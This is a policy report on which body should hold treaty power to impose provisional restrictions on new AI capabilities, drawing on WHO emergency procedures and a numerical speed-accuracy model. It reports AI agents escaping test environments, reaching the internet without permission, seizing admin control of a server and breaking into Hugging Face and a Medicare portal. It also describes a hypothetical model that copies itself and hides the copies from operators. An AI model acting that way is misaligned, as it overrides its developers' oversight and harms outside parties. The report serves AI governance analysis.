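# Who should be empowered to trigger provisional restrictions on new AI capabilities

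## What is a power to trigger provisional restrictions, and who has one now?

A provisional restriction on an AI capability is a limit on developing, releasing or giving access to that capability, which lasts until a fuller decision replaces it. Trigger power is the legal authority to put such a limit into effect, and the trigger holder is the person or body that holds it. No AI treaty has created a trigger holder, though several published drafts and proposals divide up the work one would do.

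Suppose an AI treaty restricts two capabilities by name: designing biological weapons and running large cyberattacks. A developer in a member state finishes training a new model. During testing, the model copies itself onto outside servers and hides the copies from the servers' operators. The treaty doesn't name that ability. The developer plans to release the model in three weeks, and the treaty's members next meet in seven months. If the members want to stop the release together, somebody must have the authority to act for them before they meet.

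Even a catch-all ban needs somebody to decide which systems it covers. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty under which states would prohibit human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems". Until somebody decides that the self-copying model is highly dangerous, each government can interpret that phrase as it likes.

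### The steps of a trigger decision

The word "trigger" tends to merge seven separate acts.

| Step | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Someone finds evidence of the ability | The developer's testers see the model copying itself |
| Alerting | The finder passes the evidence to those who can act | The developer tells its government, which tells the other members |
| Proposing | A person or body formally asks for a restriction and drafts its terms | A scientific panel advises a ban on release |
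| Imposing | The trigger holder brings the restriction into force | Members must block the release from a stated date |
| Confirming | A second body approves the restriction, or it lapses | A council of states votes within thirty days |
| Reviewing | A body re-examines the evidence while the restriction applies | Outside testers check whether a fix works |
| Ending | A body lifts the restriction, lets it expire or makes it permanent | The full membership adopts a rule on self-copying |

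Strictly speaking, only the power to impose a restriction is trigger power, but the other steps can matter as much in practice. If a restriction can begin only on a panel's proposal, the panel can prevent one by not proposing it. The default rule also matters a great deal, because it determines what happens to a restriction when the reviewing body does nothing or cannot agree. Opponents only need to stall if the restriction lapses by default, but they have to win a vote if it continues, which gives the trigger holder's first decision far more weight.

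A body may be responsible for one step without the others. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which covers only alerting. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among several institutions. A council would make the main political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and a separate mechanism would settle disputes. In Miotti's draft, leaders would warn each other over a hotline, individual states would do the halting, an agency would adjust the thresholds, and the parties would review the whole arrangement at least once a year.

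### What a restriction can cover

Training is the earliest stage at which a government can intervene. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a scheme based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Regulators would begin by requiring risk assessments before the largest training runs and might later approve each run in advance. They would halt runs that broke the rules. But as Belfield points out, people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

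Rules on training therefore tend to use the amount of computation as a proxy. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield gives 10^26 FLOP as the level above which extra scrutiny had become standard by 2024. Miotti's draft would have banned training above 10^24 FLOP, but OpenAI's GPT-4 had already used about twenty times that much, 2 × 10^25 by Belfield's figure. These limits are one kind of capability threshold, which is a defined level of ability, or a proxy for it, at which an obligation begins. A computation limit does little about the self-copying model if its ability to copy itself came from a new training method that needs little computation, and not from size. Miotti expected dangerous systems to need less computation as methods improved, and so provided for yearly revision of the thresholds.

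The next stage is release, which is the obvious point to act in the example because the model has not yet left the company. Belfield describes a "release gate", where regulators authorise a high-risk model only after independent tests and can demand more tests or stronger safeguards first. After release, a government can still order the developer to cut off access to a model that runs on the developer's servers. This does not work once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because nobody can recall the copies.

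A restriction could also apply to research, for instance by stopping a line of experiments or delaying publication of a training method. This is the most intrusive option because it takes effect before anyone has a product to sell.

Any of these can be partial. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose tiers: no international rules for low-risk systems, licensing for riskier ones, development only inside a joint international laboratory for very high-risk ones, and a ban on extreme-risk systems until sufficient safety measures exist. A provisional restriction could move a model up a tier for some weeks while testers evaluate it.

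### Orders, recommendations and duties to meet

A duty to meet obliges states to talk. A recommendation goes further because a body publicly tells governments what they should do, but each government can decline. For example, the head of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency and issue advice on travel and trade, but cannot make states follow it. A binding order creates a legal obligation as soon as it takes effect, so a state that ignores it breaks the treaty.

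Even a binding order needs a national government to carry it out, because treaties bind states and the self-copying model belongs to a company. Unless that government already has a domestic law allowing it to stop the release, it must wait for its legislature to pass one. Miotti proposes an emergency response plan, in which each state would build, and regularly test, the capacity to halt a training run or withdraw access to a model.

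His draft does not give any international body the power to order a state to use its plan. The agency that would adjust the thresholds would not exist when the treaty came into force, because the parties would only promise to negotiate its creation. Until they finished, the yearly conference would be the only regular meeting where they could make joint decisions, which in the example means waiting the seven months.

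### Four candidates and four tests

A director-general heads the secretariat, or permanent staff, of an international organisation. If given the power to trigger provisional restrictions, this official could order them on the day the evidence arrived, without a vote.

A standing scientific panel is a permanent body of experts who serve as individuals, not as government delegates. Most proposals give such a panel an advisory role, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues do with their commission. If the panel could trigger restrictions itself, its technical findings would directly create legal obligations.

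An executive council is a small group of member states that acts for all members between full meetings. Its delegates take instructions from their governments, so its decisions carry political authority and involve the usual bargaining.

A qualified group of parties is a set of treaty members that is large or varied enough under a stated voting rule to act for all members. The group need not be a permanent body. A treaty might let any two-thirds of the members act by written vote, or require that the two-thirds include the states where the leading developers are based. The voting rule largely determines who can block a restriction.

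In comparing the four candidates, this report defines speed as the time from when the trigger holder receives credible evidence to when developers must comply. That includes time spent turning an international order into a domestic one, but not time spent detecting the capability, because all four candidates would depend on much the same testers and informants.

Legitimacy has four parts. States should have consented in advance to be bound by such decisions. The holder of the power should have the expertise to judge the evidence, or be able to call on it. The procedure should be fair, which at a minimum means giving the affected state and developer the reasons for the order and a chance to respond, afterwards if there is no time before it is issued. The holder should also be accountable, which means some other body must be able to overturn the decision or remove the person who made it. A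 holder can do well on one part and badly on another. For example, independent experts may judge a test result better than diplomats can, but no electorate or government is answerable for their decisions.

Great-power acceptance means whether the United States and China would join a treaty containing the trigger, stay in it, and obey an order against one of their own companies. Signing would be easier than staying in or obeying. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned in November 2026 that two countries and a limited number of companies hold the capacity to weaponise AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If either power refused the treaty, a large share of the most capable developers would be outside it.

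Capture occurs when a state, company or other interest steers a decision-maker that is meant to judge it impartially. A developer may persuade the holder of the power to ignore a real danger, or a government may push for a restriction because it would hurt a foreign rival. The structure of the industry makes the risk serious. Belfield reckoned that international rules could focus on five to ten companies. That makes supervision easier, but the holder will often depend on the firms it may have to restrict for its evidence, and perhaps for its staff.

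### Who can restrict an AI capability today

No international body has a standing power to restrict a newly found AI capability. The UN Security Council comes closest. Under the UN Charter, the Council can order every member state to take non-military measures once it finds a threat to the peace, and the Charter does not rule out AI as the subject. But any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto such an order. The Council has used its recent meetings on AI to hear from speakers. In September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told it that governments should license frontier AI, the most advanced systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but only to assess evidence and report on it.

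Political pressure for stronger measures grew during the autumn, and *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed one such appeal. On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He did not ask for a power to trigger restrictions. The summit was meant to find common principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, not to adopt a treaty or binding rules, according to *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, by the Romanian agency Mediafax.

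The two leading AI powers, the US and China, have gone no further in their agreements with each other. Their September agreement provides for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, according to both governments' accounts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). By November they also planned to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. That month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This last agreement limits how the two militaries use AI, but it is a fixed commitment on one subject, and Bessent described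 no procedure for adding a new restriction when a new danger appears.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not create a trigger holder. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026). Under the convention's text, reproduced with a commentary in Rotenberg's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the parties meet in a conference that consults, exchanges information and makes recommendations. The organisation's Secretary General can convene the conference whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties asks. The parties could therefore meet quickly about the self-copying model, but they could not order anyone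 to hold it back.

Article 16 of the convention mentions moratoriums and bans but leaves them to individual states. Each party must assess the need for such a measure on "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Two parties could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both comply with the convention.

The convention's scope is a further obstacle. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The model in the example might therefore not be subject to the convention's rules at all before release. However, parties must, as appropriate, tell one another about significant risks that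 have arisen in research, even though the convention mostly does not provide for restrictions at that stage.

The convention is not in force either. It takes effect three to four months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three are by Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026 and one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a Council of Europe member state. The United States had signed but not ratified it. China did not help draft it and could join only by invitation, with the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

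Every party would have to accept an amendment adding a trigger, so one government could block it. A supplementary agreement is more plausible, since the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, but it would bind only the states that joined.

Regional and national authorities, by contrast, can already act. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it, and the US government issued an order on two Anthropic models in June 2026. Such powers come from control over a market or over the companies, and many states have little of either. These states are also short of people to respond when something goes wrong. According to figures that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, presented at Bridgetown and Mediafax reported, high-income countries have about 500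 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six.

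## How fast must the trigger be, and what do mistakes cost?

How fast a trigger must be depends on how quickly harm can follow the first signs of a new capability. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 provide evidence about this timing. In both, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves, broke into other organisations' computers during the company's testing and training. In June, an agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July, a large group of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

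### Two incidents, day by day

The July dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the attack. Most of the Australian dates come from government emails and text messages released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* set out in chronological order. Days count from the start of each break-in.

| | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
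| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI finds evidence | 19 July (day 8); links it to the attack on 20 July (day 9) | By 12 August (day 54) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July (day 9) | 10 September (day 83) |
| A public authority is told | By 16 July (day 5), by Hugging Face | 10 September (day 83), by OpenAI |
| The public is told | 16 July (day 5), by Hugging Face; 21 July (day 10), by OpenAI | Late September (about day 97), by the prime minister |

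Hugging Face gave law enforcement early notice of the intrusion in July but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The authorities therefore had no model to restrict until 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack. OpenAI's later account of the initial response describes contacts with Hugging Face and with the maker of the software that the agents had exploited, but gives no date for notifying a government.

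Stopping the model also took time, even though the developer wanted to stop it. OpenAI blocked the tests on 20 July but did not end all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July. It shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

### Where the time went

In the July case, OpenAI missed its best chances to act before the attack began. Around 26 May one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. The responders took the server offline, but testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond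 sooner.

The dates before 7 July are based solely on OpenAI's account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the two research groups that reviewed the incident, to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

If a treaty had obliged OpenAI to pass on the 27 June alarm the same day, an official who needed one day to act could have stopped the tests on 28 June, 13 days before the attack. A council that needed 15 days would have acted on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. Both would have acted in time if OpenAI had reported the May signal, but only the official would have if OpenAI had waited until 5 July to report. This is all in hindsight, but the staff who investigated the June alarm saw no need to stop the tests, and an outside official with the same evidence might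 have agreed.

No treaty body could have stopped the attack once it started. The agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours. The broadcaster KQED reported more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face's own staff ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A provisional restriction could have helped earlier, by stopping the tests, or later, by keeping the same model out of use.

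In the Medicare case, the prime minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to record the incident. It found the break-in only because the company had begun reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

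OpenAI then emailed a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public, even though it had better contacts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The Australian government took the last nine days. Staff at the responsible agency, Services Australia, saw the email on 11 September, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

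Even a trigger holder who could act within an hour could not have started before day 83. The report went to Services Australia's security staff, who correctly treated the problem as a flaw in their server and rated its impact as low. For a trigger holder, it mattered more that a model had found a way around a barrier. A treaty would need to send such reports to people who evaluate models as well as to those who repair servers.

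Existing law did little to speed things up. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a state emergency-services official said in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. The law firm O'Melveny's summary of the law says that loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer to get round its controls qualifies even if nobody is hurt, but escaping from a test and breaking into another company does not qualify in itself.

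Even if the attack had qualified, a 15-day limit starting on 11 July would have ended on 26 July, five days after OpenAI went public. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill describes a shorter 24-hour limit for imminent threats, which is closer to what a trigger would need.

Australia now plans its own reporting duty, though it is unclear how strict it will be. Companies will have to report rogue behaviour immediately, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But the government accepted a weaker recommendation, that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which would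 give them a reason not to wait.

A duty to report incidents still applies only after something has gone wrong. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before any reportable incident occurs, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. He wants developers to notify a regulator confidentially when a model has serious cyber capability and people could foreseeably be exposed to it. Such a notice is a better starting point than an incident report for a trigger aimed at capabilities, because a worrying test result can arrive weeks before an attack.

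Earlier reports would also be less certain. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that the company had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). There could be many such reports. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). That figure comes from a party to the lawsuit, and OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has identified the same problem. If both are right, a trigger holder would regularly receive partial reports and sometimes misjudge them.

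### Two ways to be wrong

If a trigger holder restricts a capability that turns out to be harmless, the developer loses sales and time, and its customers lose a tool they may depend on. A restriction can also affect many more people than intended. According to Biometric Update, a US order in June against foreign users' access led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone for 18 days. Broad restrictions also delay legitimate security research and burden smaller developers more than large ones. After several needless restrictions, developers would have less reason to report warning signs, and governments would have less reason to enforce orders.

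The opposite error, leaving a dangerous capability unrestricted, mostly harms outsiders. Hugging Face lost four private code repositories to OpenAI's agents, though it had no say in OpenAI's decision to test its models with some safeguards disabled. Australians also had no say in the test that led an agent to their Medicare portal. Neither incident was a catastrophe, and Marles called the impact of the second "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But a more serious error would also mostly expose people who had never dealt with the developer.

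A missed danger usually becomes obvious afterwards, but a needless restriction may never be recognized as needless, because nobody sees what the model would have done without it. An official who expects blame for a disaster may therefore restrict too readily. A government whose own company is under suspicion will notice the lost business first and may be too reluctant to restrict.

### An illustrative model of speed against accuracy

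A simple model with hypothetical numbers can illustrate how the two errors trade off against delay.

Suppose a trigger holder receives reports of possibly dangerous capabilities, and a share *p* of them concern a real danger. The holder restricts a share *s* of the dangerous capabilities, which is the hit rate, and a share *f* of the harmless ones, which is the false-alarm rate. An immediate restriction on a real danger would avoid harm worth *H*. Every restriction costs *C*, in the same units. The holder takes *d* days to act, and after *D* days, the useful window, acting no longer helps. The average net benefit per report is:

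Net benefit = p·s·H·(1 − d/D) − C·[p·s + (1 − p)·f]

The first part is the harm avoided, which shrinks by the same amount each day. The second part is the losses caused by all the restrictions, justified or not.

Suppose one report in ten is real (p = 0.1), each restriction causes a loss of 4 units, and the window is 30 days. A fast official acts after one day, catches 90 per cent of the real dangers and wrongly restricts 30 per cent of the harmless capabilities. A slower council takes 15 days, catches 80 per cent and wrongly restricts 5 per cent. The official's net benefit is 0.087H − 1.44, and the council's is 0.04H − 0.5. The two are equal at H = 20.

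| Harm avoidable (H) | Fast official | Slower council |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| 16 | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 2.04 | 1.10 |

Out of 1,000 reports, 100 would concern a real danger. The official would restrict 90 of those along with 270 harmless capabilities, so three in four restrictions would be mistakes. The council would restrict 80 dangerous capabilities and 45 harmless ones. Above H = 20, the official still does better, because the official acts after one day, when nearly all the harm can still be avoided, while the council acts after 15 days, when only half can. Below 20, the council does better, because the official's false alarms do more harm than the extra speed prevents. Below 12.5, neither the official nor the council is worth having.

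With these numbers, the official is the better choice when the harm is more than five times the cost of a restriction. A lower cost therefore strengthens the case for speed, just as a greater harm does. If a restriction cost 2 units instead of 4, for example because it delayed a release rather than withdrawing a product already in use, the tie would occur at H = 10 instead of H = 20.

Accuracy matters too. If the official could cut false alarms from 30 to 10 per cent without acting more slowly or missing more dangers, the official would outperform the council at every level of harm where either does any good. Having good testers on call might therefore help more than changing who holds the trigger.

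The length of the window can also reverse the result. With a 180-day window, the tie point rises to about H = 58, so the council is better for a much wider range of dangers. The 2026 cases don't suggest a single length for the window. The attack on Hugging Face came about 46 days after the first warning sign at OpenAI, but only six days after the last. HeadTopics reported that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. His figure is for software flaws, not new model capabilities, but a 10-hour window would be too short even for the official in this example.

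Late reporting worsens the results for both the official and the council. If a developer waits 14 days before reporting, and those days count towards the delay, both results fall below zero at H = 20. A delay of 83 days, as in the Medicare case, would be almost three times as long as the 30-day window.

### What the model leaves out

The formula uses one average figure for harm, *H*, although real dangers range from a nuisance to a catastrophe. Anyone who believes that even a few reports concern a possible catastrophe can enter a very large *H*, which makes the fast official the better choice under the formula almost regardless of false alarms. Much of the disagreement over who should hold the trigger is about the size of *H*, which nobody can measure in advance.

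In the formula, a mistaken restriction also causes the same loss whether it lasts a week or a year, though an expiry date would reduce the actual loss. The formula adds a developer's losses to the harm suffered by strangers as if the same people bore both, so it doesn't show whether the result is fair.

The one-day delay assumed for the official is optimistic if it has to include compliance, since OpenAI needed five days to stop its own model completely. The assumption that the council uses its 15 days to become more accurate favours the council, which might use them to bargain instead.

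The steady daily decline in benefit is perhaps the least realistic assumption. If a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the benefit of a restriction disappears that day, while the burden on law-abiding users remains. In the earlier example of the self-copying model, release was three weeks away. If that release would publish the weights, the council has 21 days to act. Taking 15 days would leave little margin for a late report, and a restriction imposed after 22 days would achieve almost nothing.

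In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, so governments would have to monitor far more places. He gives the same rating to developing such a model, even if the company keeps it private, because the developer's government could not prove to other states that every copy was gone. The ratings are his own judgements, and his definition of a dangerous model is broad enough to include models that somebody could modify to help build a more dangerous one.

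Barnett proposes that governments prevent the training of such models, which in practice means limiting computation. This avoids most late restrictions, but governments then have to act before anyone can test what the model does, when false alarms are hardest to avoid.

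## Should a director-general be able to act alone?

The main argument for giving a director-general trigger power is speed. The closest working example is the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), who can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under the International Health Regulations, which are binding rules on the spread of disease. The declaration is a public warning, and the advice that follows is not binding.

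### How WHO declares an emergency

The Regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), gives this procedure:

1. A government assesses an unusual outbreak with a standard decision chart. If the outbreak may be a PHEIC, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. WHO can also use reports from other sources, but it must first ask the government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply.
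2. If the Director-General thinks a PHEIC is occurring, he or she consults the affected state. They have 48 hours to agree.
3. The Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee, choosing its experts from a standing roster to suit the event. If the affected state agrees that there is an emergency, the committee advises on what to recommend. If the state disagrees, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency at all.
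4. The Director-General makes the final decision, after considering the committee's advice, the state's information, the decision chart, the scientific evidence and the risks to health and international traffic.
5. If there is a PHEIC, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. They cannot outlast the second World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, after the declaration.

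The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state, which can also present its case to the committee but cannot ask for a postponement. The Director-General can declare an emergency even if both the state and the committee object, and the declaration lasts until the Director-General ends it.

Governments revised the Regulations in 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic, and the changes took effect for most of them on 19 September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alarm called a pandemic emergency, which is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions. The disease must have spread widely within several states, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also exceed or threaten to exceed what their health systems can handle, cause or threaten substantial social or economic disruption, and require rapid, coordinated action across governments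 and societies. The Director-General decides whether an event meets these conditions, but declaring a pandemic emergency does not give the Director-General power to order governments to act.

A procedure like this would be fast enough for the earlier example of the self-copying AI model, which its developer plans to release in three weeks. Suppose the developer's government reports the model on day 1 and spends the full 48 hours disagreeing, and a committee meets two days later. The director-general could declare an emergency on day 5. If recommendations took as long as they did for Ebola in May 2026, they might follow on day 8, 13 days before the release. The government could still let the release go ahead.

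### Four declarations compared

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Director-General since 2017, made all four of the decisions below. The last column counts from the committee's first meeting on the outbreak, so it excludes any earlier delay.

| Emergency | Committee's advice | Declaration | Days after first meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | Against in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019; in favour on 17 July 2019 | 17 July 2019 | 273 |
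| COVID-19 | Divided on 22 and 23 January 2020; in favour on 30 January | 30 January 2020 | 8 |
| Mpox | Against on 23 June 2022; divided on 21 July | 23 July 2022 | 30 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), DRC and Uganda | None before the declaration; in favour on 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | −2 |

In the first Ebola case, Tedros declared an emergency only when the committee advised it. The committee had advised against it at three earlier meetings. By the time he declared it, the outbreak had killed about 1,700 people, according to Eccleston-Turner's *Ebola epidemic officially declared a global health emergency*. A positive test in Goma, a major city, prompted the decision. The patient was a pastor who had travelled from Butembo.

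Many specialists thought the declaration came far too late. The health lawyer Gostin (2019) argued in *Long past time WHO takes crucial step in declaring Ebola an emergency* that the Regulations require a high risk of international spread, not actual spread, and that this risk had been clear for a long time. Rebecca Katz of Georgetown University said that almost all legal and policy experts agreed, according to a news summary by the health research organisation KFF.

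With COVID-19, the committee was almost evenly split at its first meeting, and Tedros waited. A week later the committee met again and recommended a declaration, which he made the same day. By then, WHO had counted 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

At the committee's second meeting on mpox, nine members opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. Tedros declared one two days later, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

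In 2026 Tedros acted before the committee had met. On 15 May the authorities announced an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. On 17 May, after consulting the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda, he declared a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) cites Article 12(2) of the Regulations, which covers consultation with the affected states, as the basis for the decision.

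Three days after the declaration, Tedros told reporters that it was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). By then WHO knew of almost 600 suspected cases. The committee had met on 19 May and agreed with him on both points. He issued temporary recommendations on 22 May, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

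The legal basis for this sequence is somewhat debatable. When the affected states agree that there is an emergency, Article 12(2) requires the Director-General to ask the committee about recommendations but does not mention asking it about the declaration. However, Article 12(4) lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider before declaring, and on 17 May the committee had not yet given any. Because the committee agreed two days later, the question had little practical effect. It would matter much more if a committee disagreed after the fact, especially if the declaration had already stopped a company from releasing a product.

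Later events suggest the alarm was justified. On 18 August, the committee advised that the epidemic in the DRC was still a PHEIC, and Tedros agreed, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The committee called the epidemic's continuing growth there a grave concern, although Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July. WHO (2026) updated its recommendations again in November.

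### The case for one official

The mpox case is the best evidence for giving the decision to one person. If the committee had decided by majority vote, it would not have declared an emergency in July 2022, although about 75 countries had already reported cases. Tedros could act on the minority's arguments, and he had to defend the decision as his own. It is much harder to hold any one member responsible when a committee declines to act.

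It is less clear whether the mpox declaration was correct. Cases fell sharply over the following months, and WHO ended the emergency in May 2023. The declaration may have worked, or the outbreak may have been going to decline anyway. The same doubt would apply to many restrictions on AI models.

A director-general can act on a weekend and has a permanent staff to collect evidence. A council can also have staff collect evidence, but its members then have to ask their governments how to vote.

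But legal authority alone does not make an official act quickly. Tedros had the same power to overrule the committee in 2018 as in 2022, and he chose to follow its advice for nine months. It is unclear why he later acted more independently. He may have learned from COVID-19, or he may have had more freedom once he no longer needed votes. Governments re-elected him in May 2022, two months before the mpox declaration, and the Health Assembly's rules allow only one renewal, so he could not stand again. Four decisions by one person are too few to show which explanation is right, but if the second is right, that would be a reason to give a trigger holder a single term.

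Skipping the committee in May 2026 also brought the alarm forward by only two days. The illustrative model in the previous section gives a rough estimate of the effect of such a delay. With the 30-day window and 20 units of avoidable harm, waiting two more days for expert advice would lower the fast official's net benefit from 0.30 to 0.18 per report. The advice would make up for this if it reduced the false-alarm rate from 30 per cent to below about 27 per cent. At 40 units of harm, the rate would have to fall below about 23 per cent.

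With those numbers, even moderately useful advice is worth a two-day wait. If the window were only 10 hours, the wait would make the restriction useless. A treaty could therefore require the director-general to consult experts before imposing a restriction, unless the harm was likely to occur before they could meet. In that case, the director-general would have to consult them immediately after imposing it.

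### Unclear reasons and dependence on the affected state

The Emergency Committee produces only a brief summary of its discussions. The Director-General must send governments the committee's views and membership, along with the evidence for any recommendations. But Article 49, which governs the procedure, does not require the Director-General to explain a decision to reject the committee's advice.

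Even published reasons can be hard to relate to the legal test, which is whether an outbreak meets the Regulations' definition of a PHEIC. Much of the argument over declaring an emergency for Ebola was instead about whether a declaration would be useful. In April 2019 the committee's chair said it would bring no added benefit, a criterion that does not appear in the definition. Aid organisations wanted a declaration partly because it might raise money, according to Devex's *WHO declares global public health emergency in DRC Ebola outbreak*. Tedros replied that the purpose of a declaration was to prevent international spread, and that he knew of no donor who had withheld funds for lack of one.

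Private deliberation also makes it harder to rule out capture, as the dispute over committee members' ties to drug companies showed after the 2009 influenza pandemic. With AI, unclear reasons would also leave a developer unable to fix its model or challenge the order, because it would not know which test result led to the restriction. A developer can respond to a finding that the model copied itself to an outside server in a specified test, but not to a general statement of concern.

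The second weakness is that WHO depends on the affected state for information and cannot send in investigators without its permission, which gives the director-general a reason to avoid offending its government. On 28 January 2020, between the committee's two COVID-19 meetings, Tedros met President Xi Jinping in Beijing and praised China's response. Critics saw this as deference to a powerful government. His defenders could answer that WHO needed China's cooperation to send in experts, and that he declared an emergency two days later.

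The head of an AI agency would probably face the same pressure. The evidence about a new model would be on the developer's computers, in a country whose government could refuse to let inspectors in. Under the Regulations, if a state rejects WHO's help in assessing an event, WHO should share what it knows with other states when the risk is serious enough. An AI agency with a similar duty could at least warn other members that a government was refusing access.

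The 2026 declaration does not show that an official can overcome this dependence. Tedros relied on the paragraph that applies when the affected states agree. A disagreement lasting more than 48 hours would have sent the question to the committee. He acted without the committee, but apparently not against the wishes of the DRC or Uganda. Both countries are also far less able than the United States or China to resist an international agency.

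### How governments respond to an alarm

In May 2026, WHO recommended that the DRC and Uganda trace contacts, screen departing travellers and stop infected people from travelling abroad. It advised all other states against suspending flights from the two countries or refusing entry to travellers who came from them.

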